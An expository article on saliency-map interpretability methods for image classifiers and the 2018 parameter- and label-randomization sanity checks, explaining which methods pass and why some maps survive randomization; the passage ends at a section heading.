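# Saliency-map sanity checks and the case for discarding interpretability methods that fail them

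## How saliency maps worked and how they were judged before 2018

A neural network's behaviour comes from a great many learned numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers make it do. A popular tool for image networks is the saliency map, a picture that scores each part of an input by how much it is supposed to matter to the network's output. If a network labels a photograph "junco", the map should highlight the pixels that led to that label. People have wanted such maps for debugging networks, uncovering bias and justifying a diagnosis to a doctor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods drew almost the same map after the network's learned numbers were replaced with random ones. In 2025 and 2026, similar comparisons raised a similar doubt about sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for interpreting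 language models. Anyone who hopes to certify an AI system as safe by looking inside it needs to know which tools pass such tests, and whether to discard a tool that fails.

### From pixels to a gradient

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, and returns one score for each class it can name. The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifier in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the paper that later saliency methods build on, had 1,000 classes. Between the pixels and the scores lie layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and puts the results through a simple nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of $m$ layers as

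$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

where $W^l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $b^l$ its biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Without some such function the layers would collapse into one big multiplication, however many of them there were.

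Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and the network is called randomly initialized. Training runs labelled examples through it (1.2 million images for Simonyan and colleagues), computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the scores are from the right labels, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of the layers, stays the same throughout, so what the network learns from the examples is stored in its weights and biases.

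The last ingredient is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which lists, for every number in the image $x$, the rate at which the class score $S$ changes when only that number changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it by working back from the score through the layers to the pixels. A ReLU passes the backward signal through if its input on the forward pass was positive, and otherwise sets the signal to zero.

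### Seven ways to draw the map

Simonyan and colleagues began from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight tells how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function are the gradient. So the gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

and it scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change there would move the class score. (They plotted only the size of the slope, ignoring its sign, and took the largest value across the colour channels.)

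These maps were speckled, and they could miss inputs that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a network of one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it gives no credit to the network's only input.

Gradient times input tries to score contributions instead of slopes:

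$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so each pixel's slope is scaled by the pixel's own value. A pixel coded as 0 therefore can never appear on the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a classifier that correctly spots a black ball on a white background would get a map with no ball in it.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up slopes along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, to the real one:

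$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}\big(p(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1 - t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the image a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the real one. Each pixel's score is the average slope of $S$ with respect to that pixel along the path, times the pixel's total change. The scores sum to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. In the one-ReLU example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the input's score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the full change in output.

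The function $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ shows how these methods differ. At the input $(3, 1)$, the output is 5 and the gradient is $(2, -1)$. Gradient times input is $(3 \times 2,\ 1 \times -1) = (6, -1)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives the same result, because the slopes stay at 2 and −1 along the whole path and the distances are 3 and 1. These two values sum to the output, 5. At the input $(1, 3)$, the gradient is still $(2, -1)$ and ranks $x_1$ higher, while the other two methods give $(2, -3)$ and rank $x_2$ higher by size. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the other two methods measure contribution relative to zero.

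SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, attacks the speckle:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each ($g_1$, $g_2$ and so on, from a normal distribution centred on zero), computes a map $E$ for each noisy copy with one of the other methods, and averages the maps.

Guided backpropagation is older, and it changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built it out of the ordinary gradient and the "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus, an earlier way of sending a signal backward through a network. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ the signal that reaches it on the way back. Guided backpropagation passes on

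$$\mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. It throws away every negative signal as well as every signal at an inactive unit. If $z = 2$ and $R = -0.4$, the true gradient passes on −0.4 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop signals from neurons that lower the activity under study, and they acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient.

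Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across the image, and each filter $k$ in the last such layer leaves a grid $A^k$ of activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

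with $Z$ the number of cells in the grid. The map is a sum of the grids, each weighted by how much the class score responds to it on average, with negative totals set to zero. For the standard classifier VGG-16 that gives a 14 by 14 heat map, too coarse to show an ear or a stripe. Guided Grad-CAM supplies the detail by enlarging the heat map to the size of the image and multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map:

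$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

### Sharp pictures and familiar objects

Researchers chose among these methods mostly by looking at the maps. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation because its images were sharper and cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that there was "no ground truth" for a quantitative test. Following earlier work, they checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether the map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey in a photograph that also showed a spoon. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those from integrated gradients and the plain gradient.

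Other researchers applied the same standard quantitatively. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered a localization contest, where their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the task. Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two object categories each one depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. In another study, 54 workers saw maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. This study comes closer to testing whether a map reflects the network. But AlexNet and VGG-16 differ in architecture as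 well as in what they learned, and we cannot tell from the ratings which difference the workers were responding to.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared their maps with the network's behaviour, so Chaszczewicz (2023) goes too far in writing, in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, that nobody had evaluated any of these methods quantitatively. Their comparison used occlusion, a technique from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that covers a patch of the image, records how much the class score changes, and repeats this across the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This is the right kind of test, though the correlations are low. Occlusion is also an unreliable standard, because a covered image may resemble nothing in the training data,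 and the score can drop for that reason alone.

Judging maps by eye is a problem because nobody knows the correct map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, point out that knowing it would require fully understanding how the network decides, which is the understanding the maps were meant to provide. Completeness doesn't identify the correct map either. For the function above, $(6, -1)$ and $(2, 3)$ both sum to 5, and an image has many thousands of unknown scores with only a single prediction to constrain them.

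When a map highlights the background, there are at least two possible explanations. The method may be bad, or it may be correctly showing that the network uses the background. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients marked both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf under it. They report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving network from a misbehaving method, so they argued from axioms. The speckle in gradient maps is just as ambiguous. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing them away would make the map look better but reflect the network less accurately. A bad method can also look good. One that traced the outline of whatever object was in the picture would do well on sharpness and location for any network.

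As late as 2019, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues wrote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that little effort had gone into measuring whether saliency maps capture what matters to the classifier. They also found the existing metrics statistically unreliable.

### Warnings before 2018

Several groups had already found problems with saliency maps, and Adebayo and colleagues cite them. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether a map drawn for one neuron is specific to that neuron. They ran an image through AlexNet, recorded which units were active, and then started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron picked at random, and from a random mixture of all of them. The maps barely differed, particularly for deep layers, and mostly showed which units had been active. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of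 Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel found that guided backpropagation maps on VGG-16 also hardly changed from one class to another. Plain gradient maps did change a great deal in their tests, so the evidence against guided backpropagation is stronger than the evidence against the plain gradient.

Kindermans and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which a map changes although nothing relevant has. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network with the same weights that took the same digits on a scale from −1 to 0, and adjusted its biases to cancel the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both, but gradient times input did not.

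The toy function shows why. If we store both inputs one unit lower, $(3, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, and the function becomes $2x_1 - x_2 + 1$ to compensate. The output is still 5 and the gradient is still $(2, -1)$, but gradient times input is now $(4, 0)$, so the second input no longer appears in the map.

Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline and passed with a black image, whose value shifts with the scale. Adding a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant made both baselines fail, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. It is fair to say that gradient times input still correctly measures contributions from zero and that only the meaning of zero has changed, but a user can't tell this from the map.

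Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), changed the image instead of the scale. They found pairs of similar inputs with the same predicted label but very different interpretations. They traced this fragility to the network itself and did not conclude that interpretations are meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a single pixel, whose gradients fluctuated sharply between two versions of a photograph that a person could not tell apart. An unstable map may therefore accurately show an unstable gradient, but that is little help to someone who wants to know what the network relies on.

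### Exploring and verifying

How much it matters whether a saliency map is right depends on what the map is for. Selvaraju and colleagues used maps to form a hypothesis, which they then tested. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. They then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the training set and retrained, accuracy rose to 90%. Because they checked the hypothesis by counting and retraining, a wrong map would have wasted only a little of their time.

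Now suppose that an auditor looks at the maps of a hiring system, sees nothing highlighted on the faces, and signs off that the system ignores gender. Here the map is the evidence. This is verification: using a method's output as evidence that a model does or does not have a safety-relevant property. It demands more than exploring does, and Bayes' rule gives the minimum. Write $H$ for "the model has the property" and $M$ for the map that came out:

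$$\frac{P(H \mid M)}{P(\text{not } H \mid M)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(M \mid H)}{P(M \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If the method would have drawn the same map either way, the last fraction is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from the map, however convincing it looks. The output has to depend on the property being verified. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) sets a similar requirement, that saliency methods reflect meaningful properties of both the data and the network.

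Dependence alone is not enough, since the checkerboard maps depended on many things, some of them irrelevant. But its absence is decisive and can be tested for. Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of invariances, which are changes to a model or its data that leave a method's output the same. If a method has an invariance that is incompatible with the task, they argue, the user can safely reject it for that task. For $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. For a deep network and a method like guided backpropagation, the answer is not obvious from the formula, so somebody has to change the weights and compare the maps.

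## 2018: replacing the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled what a network had learned in two ways and redrew the saliency maps. In the parameter randomization test, they replaced some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the label randomization test, they trained a fresh network on the same images with the labels shuffled. The idea comes from statistics. To test whether a drug works, a researcher can randomly reassign the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients' records and recompute the difference between the groups. If the shuffled records often show a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is no evidence that the drug works. Similarly, if the map from a scrambled network looks like the original map, the original is no evidence of what the network learned.

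### From an invariance to a rejection

If a saliency method produces the same maps before and after some change to the network, an auditor who relies on the maps alone will give the same answer both times. When the change turns the right answer to the auditor's question from "yes" to "no", one of those answers is wrong. A single invariance of this kind is therefore enough to reject the method for that task.

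Whether a saliency map should stay the same after a change depends on the task. Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel scale in a way that left the network's outputs unchanged, and a user would want the map to stay the same too. Randomizing the weights destroys everything the network learned, so any question about what it learned has a different answer afterwards. A randomly initialized network is therefore a null model, a comparison case built to lack what the method claims to detect.

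Adebayo and colleagues would still accept a method that ignores the weights for tasks where knowing the network's architecture is enough, since its maps might reflect that architecture. Such a method does not help the auditor of the hiring system, because two networks with the same architecture can treat gender quite differently.

One of the peer reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noted that the tests can identify bad explanations but not good ones. A program that painted random dots, with a new pattern for every network, would pass both tests. The argument against a method that fails is also conclusive only when the maps being compared are identical. In practice they are more or less similar, so somebody has to decide how much similarity counts as failure.

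### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test mainly on three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label is among its five highest-scoring labels 93.9% of the time. The other two were a small network with two convolutional layers and a small multilayer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The team trained both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes in the same format. The small convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the perceptron 98.7%.

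The main form of the test is a cascade that randomizes the network's layers one after another, from the output down towards the pixels, and redraws the saliency map at each stage. In an example with Inception v3 and a photograph of a junco (a small bird), the map for the trained network is kept as the original. The first stage replaces the parameters of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. The second leaves that layer random and also randomizes the block below it, and so on through eleven blocks of mixed filters and then five plain convolutional layers. This makes 17 stages including the output layer, and at the last one the whole network is randomly initialized.

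At each stage, Adebayo and colleagues reset the filter weights, the biases and the batch-normalization variables, which rescale activations between layers. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

The first stage, which randomizes only the last layer, ruins the network as a classifier. The class scores become arbitrary mixtures of the activations below, and accuracy should fall to about one in 1,000, although the lower layers keep everything they learned. If a map shows why the network chose "junco" over "corn", it should change at this stage.

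By the tenth stage of a cascade, ten parts of the network are random, and we can't tell which one caused a change in the map. So Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the others at their trained values, and drew the map each time. This shows whether a method depends on the upper layers, the lower layers or both.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) argue in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a saliency map should change notably as a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. They think it is probably too strong to require that the map for an untrained network contain no information at all, because a convolutional network with random weights still responds to the structure of an image. Training only a linear layer on top of such a network gives 4% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 0.1%.

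### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that one picture of a 0 might be labeled 7 and another 3. They then trained a network until it got more than 95% of these shuffled labels right, which Zhang and others had already shown deep networks can do. Because a digit's shape no longer predicts its label, the network has to memorize the training images one by one, and it does no better than chance on new images. Finally, they drew maps for the same test images from this network and from one with the same architecture trained on the true labels.

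Both networks have trained weights and fit their training data, but only one had a relationship between images and labels to learn. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about CT scans. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same explanations as one trained on the real ones, the explanations have nothing to do with how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

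A doctor who wants a map to justify a diagnosis needs that relationship, so this invariance would rule the method out for the doctor, but perhaps not for everyone. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a published system that used guided backpropagation as one step in finding shadows in ultrasound images. A map that mostly traces the structure of the picture might be good enough there, although somebody would have to check.

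The label-shuffling test takes more compute than the parameter test because it needs a newly trained network for every comparison. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on the two small datasets but not on ImageNet, so the evidence from it is narrower.

### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared each original map with a map from a scrambled network by eye and with four numerical measures. Two of these are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by score and measure how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues chose this measure because the main use of a map is to rank the parts of an input by relevance. They averaged it over 200 test images per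 dataset.

A positive score marks a pixel that counts as evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it. The signed version of the rank correlation ranks the scores as they are, while the absolute version drops the minus signs first, so it only compares how strongly each pixel counts. The four-pixel maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(-4, -3, 2, 1)$ are identical without the minus signs, so their absolute correlation is 1. With the signs, the first pixel moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the correlation is −0.2. People looking at a greyscale map, where brightness shows magnitude, see something close to what the absolute version compares.

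The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures window by window. For windows $a$ and $b$ from the same place in the two maps, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average values in the windows, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ their variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the fraction stable when everything is near zero. The result is 1 for identical windows, and the index for the whole picture is the average over windows. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide.

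The fourth measure compares outlines. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides a picture into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records how sharply the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. (These are gradients of brightness across the picture, not gradients of a class score.) Adebayo and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms, which is high when contours run the same way in the same places. They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural photographs better than digits on an empty background.

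Adebayo and colleagues also checked what values the four similarity measures give for unrelated images. Over 50 ImageNet images, they compared gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input maps with random noise, and every measure came out within 0.005 of zero. Pairs of random images gave similar values, apart from a HOG correlation of 0.078 for uniform noise. So a high value means that two maps share something. But these comparisons establish only the low end of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't set a threshold above which a method fails. They sorted the methods by judgement, using the pictures and the curves together.

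### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Both maps changed as random weights replaced the trained ones, layer by layer from the top of the network down. After training on shuffled labels, the gradient maps and their SmoothGrad version changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated from the label-test plots that the signed rank correlation for Grad-CAM was almost 0, which is the desired result.

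A method could pass and still leave something recognizable in its maps. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that SmoothGrad maps of the randomized network look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues had been harsher on the gradient, reporting that its rank correlation fell at first and then stayed remarkably consistent as the middle blocks were randomized. The verdict on Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. On SSIM, Grad-CAM was at the top of the plot for Inception v3, together with the two methods that failed. This is probably because a Grad-CAM map is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the image, so it is smooth or empty inside most five-pixel windows, and SSIM counts two flat windows with similar averages as nearly identical.

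Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the conference version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that the two methods showed "no change regardless of model degradation" for every architecture and dataset. Randomizing any single layer also left the maps almost unchanged. Their medical example was an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights.

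Adebayo and colleagues later corrected the strongest part of this in an erratum published with their code. They write that guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers but not to all of the weights. When they randomized the lower layers of Inception v3, the map became distorted, though the map from a fully random network still looked very similar to the input image. The X-ray example is hard to reconcile with this correction, so it is safer not to rely on the example.

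The correction rules out the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether, but it matters less than it might seem. The upper layers turn the network's activations into separate scores for classes such as "junco" and "corn". A map that stays the same when those layers are random cannot show why the network chose one class over another, which is what most users wanted from it. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation maps hardly change from one class to the next.

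The evidence against Guided Grad-CAM is less clear. Its map is the Grad-CAM map multiplied by the guided backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map changes under randomization, so the product should keep its fine detail but highlight different regions. However, a reviewer of the submitted version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM images looked identical to the guided backpropagation images, pixel for pixel, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero and the product should have been zero too. The method's failure may therefore be partly due to how Adebayo and colleagues computed the map.

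Integrated gradients and gradient times input fall in between. In the cascade on the junco photograph, the bird is still visible after many blocks are randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also stay high, mainly because both methods multiply by the image. But the signed rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients overlap, so the three methods are equally sensitive by this measure.

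Shuffling the labels gave the same split. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, the signs changed but the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible, especially on MNIST, where the background is zero and drops out of any product with the input. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake an integrated gradients or gradient times input map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

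The map's information about the network is in its signs, so a person who looks only at brightness will miss it. Adebayo and colleagues don't count these two methods as plain failures. They describe a mismatch between how the maps look and how their values rank. Whether the signs or the sizes should decide if a method passes became a point of dispute. Either way, this is a problem for auditors, because people mostly use these maps by looking at them.

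### An edge detector as a comparison

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks places where brightness changes sharply. A reviewer identified the one in the paper as a Sobel detector, which compares the pixels to the left and right of each point, and those above and below it. It uses no training data or neural network, so its output depends only on the image. No change to a classifier can affect that output, and nobody would use it to explain a classifier.

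Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector on photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier, and found that some of the results looked very similar to saliency maps from Inception v3. Guided backpropagation and its variants, which had hardly reacted to randomization, produced the closest maps by SSIM. The team also multiplied a photograph by the output of the edge detector, which blacks out everything except the edges, and made new saliency maps for the result. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph, as expected if these methods mostly use the edges.

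An edge map of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "junco" because the bird's outline coincides with what a person thinks is relevant to that label. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. They suggest that some saliency methods may amount to image processing without any learning, such as edge detection, segmentation or denoising.

Similarity to an edge detector is weak evidence against a method, though. Networks do process edges, as a reviewer pointed out, and a correct map of a network that relied on outlines would show outlines. Another reviewer objected that the maps were only somewhat similar to edges and that the differences could reflect the model. The randomization tests avoid this problem because they compare the same method's maps of two different networks. If edges appear because the trained network relies on them, they should fade or move when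 the training is undone.

### How strong the rejection is

In the body of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues write that a user who finds an incompatible invariance can "safely reject the method". They say that methods that fail the tests cannot support tasks that require explanations to be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data, such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data, and explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs that a model learned. They sound more cautious in the conclusion, where they say that they looked mainly at two invariances, that many others are worth investigating, and that they hope the paper will be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

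The two passages are compatible because the rejection applies to a method only for a particular use. Guided backpropagation is rejected as a way to explain why a network chose one class over another, because randomizing the network's upper layers has little effect on the map. The rejection doesn't extend to uses that don't depend on what those layers learned. But the listed tasks cover most of the reasons people had for drawing saliency maps of a classifier, so in practice the rejection is broad. A method that fails for all of them is useful for little besides showing edges, which an edge detector can do with less computation.

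Readers have tended to remember the strong version. Mucsányi and colleagues call the sanity check the bare minimum for an explanation method and describe a method that fails it as unusable, without mentioning the task. Others now routinely run the cascade on their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to maps for a transformer (a newer type of network than the convolutional ones of 2018) and measures the change with absolute rank and Pearson correlations. Randomizing all the blocks changed the maps a great deal, which is a reason not to reject them, though the program that paints random dots would give the same result.

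## 2018 to 2020: why some maps survive randomization

If a map keeps its shape after someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers, the shape must come from the image, the architecture or the rule for drawing the map. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers worked out four ways in which these can produce a convincing picture with little help from training, and some methods are affected by more than one.

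### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both finish by multiplying a set of slopes by the image, or by its difference from a baseline. Take a row of ten pixels, eight of them black:

$$x = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

Let $u$ and $v$ be the slopes of the class score in two unrelated networks. Whatever their values, $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$ are zero at the same eight black pixels. Suppose the slopes at the two bright pixels are 0.6 and −1.2 in the first network and −0.9 and 0.5 in the second. The slopes then have opposite signs at both pixels, and a different pixel matters more in each network. But if we plot only absolute values, both maps show two bright pixels on a black background.

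The rank correlation between these two maps is 0.975 if signs are ignored and −1 if they are kept. For random $u$ and $v$, the correlation ignoring signs cannot fall below 0.975 in this example, as long as no slope is exactly zero. The signed correlation averages zero, because $-v$ is as likely as $v$ and reverses the ranking. This matches the gap between the two correlations that Adebayo and colleagues found for integrated gradients and gradient times input.

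Photographs contain few exact zeros, so the effect could have been weaker in them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by multiplying ImageNet images by pairs of random vectors, and the images still dominated the products.

For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the slopes are $w$ along the whole path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w\, dt = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

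and the scores sum to $w \cdot x - w \cdot \bar{x} = f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, as completeness requires. Adebayo and colleagues print $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$ instead, because a stray factor of the path variable stands inside their integral. For $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, their formula gives $(3, -0.5)$, which sums to 2.5 when the output is 5. The slip halves every score and leaves the look of the map unchanged, so their argument survives it.

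Completeness does not guarantee that a map reflects what the model has learned. If the weights $w$ are random, the scores still sum exactly to the change in the random model's output, and the map is a noisy copy of the image.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much the multiplier $(x - \bar{x})$ contributes by drawing integrated gradients maps for an Inception network with and without it while randomizing the layers from the top. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their structural similarity to the original was almost half as high. They averaged over only ten images, but the difference is large.

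They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Here the maps changed under randomization even with the multiplier in place. The long list of numbers that represents a word has no outline for the multiplier to carry over, and adding up a word's scores across that list lets positive and negative values cancel. (A random network can preserve other kinds of structure in text, which becomes important for sparse autoencoders.)

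Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend drawing the map with and without multiplying by the input image, to show how much of the map comes from the image alone.

### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the simplest convolutional network there is, with one 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

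where $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the filter's output at position $(i, j)$. Each pixel away from the border enters nine of these outputs, the one at its own position and the eight around it. The output at position $(i+p, j+q)$ multiplies the pixel by the filter weight $w_{pq}$, and the ReLU passes that output on only if it is positive. So the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\; w_{pq}$$

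with $a$ equal to 1 where the output is positive and 0 where it is not. The image affects a pixel's slope only through this local pattern of ones and zeros. Inside a uniform region all nine outputs are equal, so every pixel gets the same slope, either the sum of the filter's weights or zero. The pattern can change only where the brightness does.

A one-dimensional example with two arbitrary filters shows the result. The image is a row of pixels whose values jump from 1 to 5, and each end value repeats beyond the row. Filter A outputs twice the pixel, plus its left neighbour, minus its right neighbour. Filter B outputs twice the right neighbour, minus the pixel, minus twice the left neighbour.

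| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope with filter A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope with filter B | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Filter A is active everywhere except at pixel 4, where its output is $2 + 1 - 5 = -2$. Filter B is active only at pixels 4 and 5. The two filters are very different, yet both maps are flat except around the jump. Some filters miss some edges because their outputs have the same sign on both sides of the jump and at the jump, but a layer has many filters, so others can detect those edges.

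The gradient is correct in this example, because a random network of this kind does respond differently at edges. The error would be to treat the edge as something the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers. It can't be the full explanation, since the plain gradient of a deep random network looks mostly like noise.

Image structure can also survive because the lower layers are still trained. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection networks, ran the parameter randomization test on 40 images of apple plants. The rank correlation for SmoothGrad was 0.75 after the classifier layer was randomized and 0.81 after the last feature block was too, while Grad-CAM's fell to 0.39 at the first step. The study attributes SmoothGrad's persistence to low-level image structure that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned.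 That seems right for the top of the network, but SmoothGrad's correlation dropped to 0.32 once the next blocks were randomized, so its maps did depend on the trained layers further down.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

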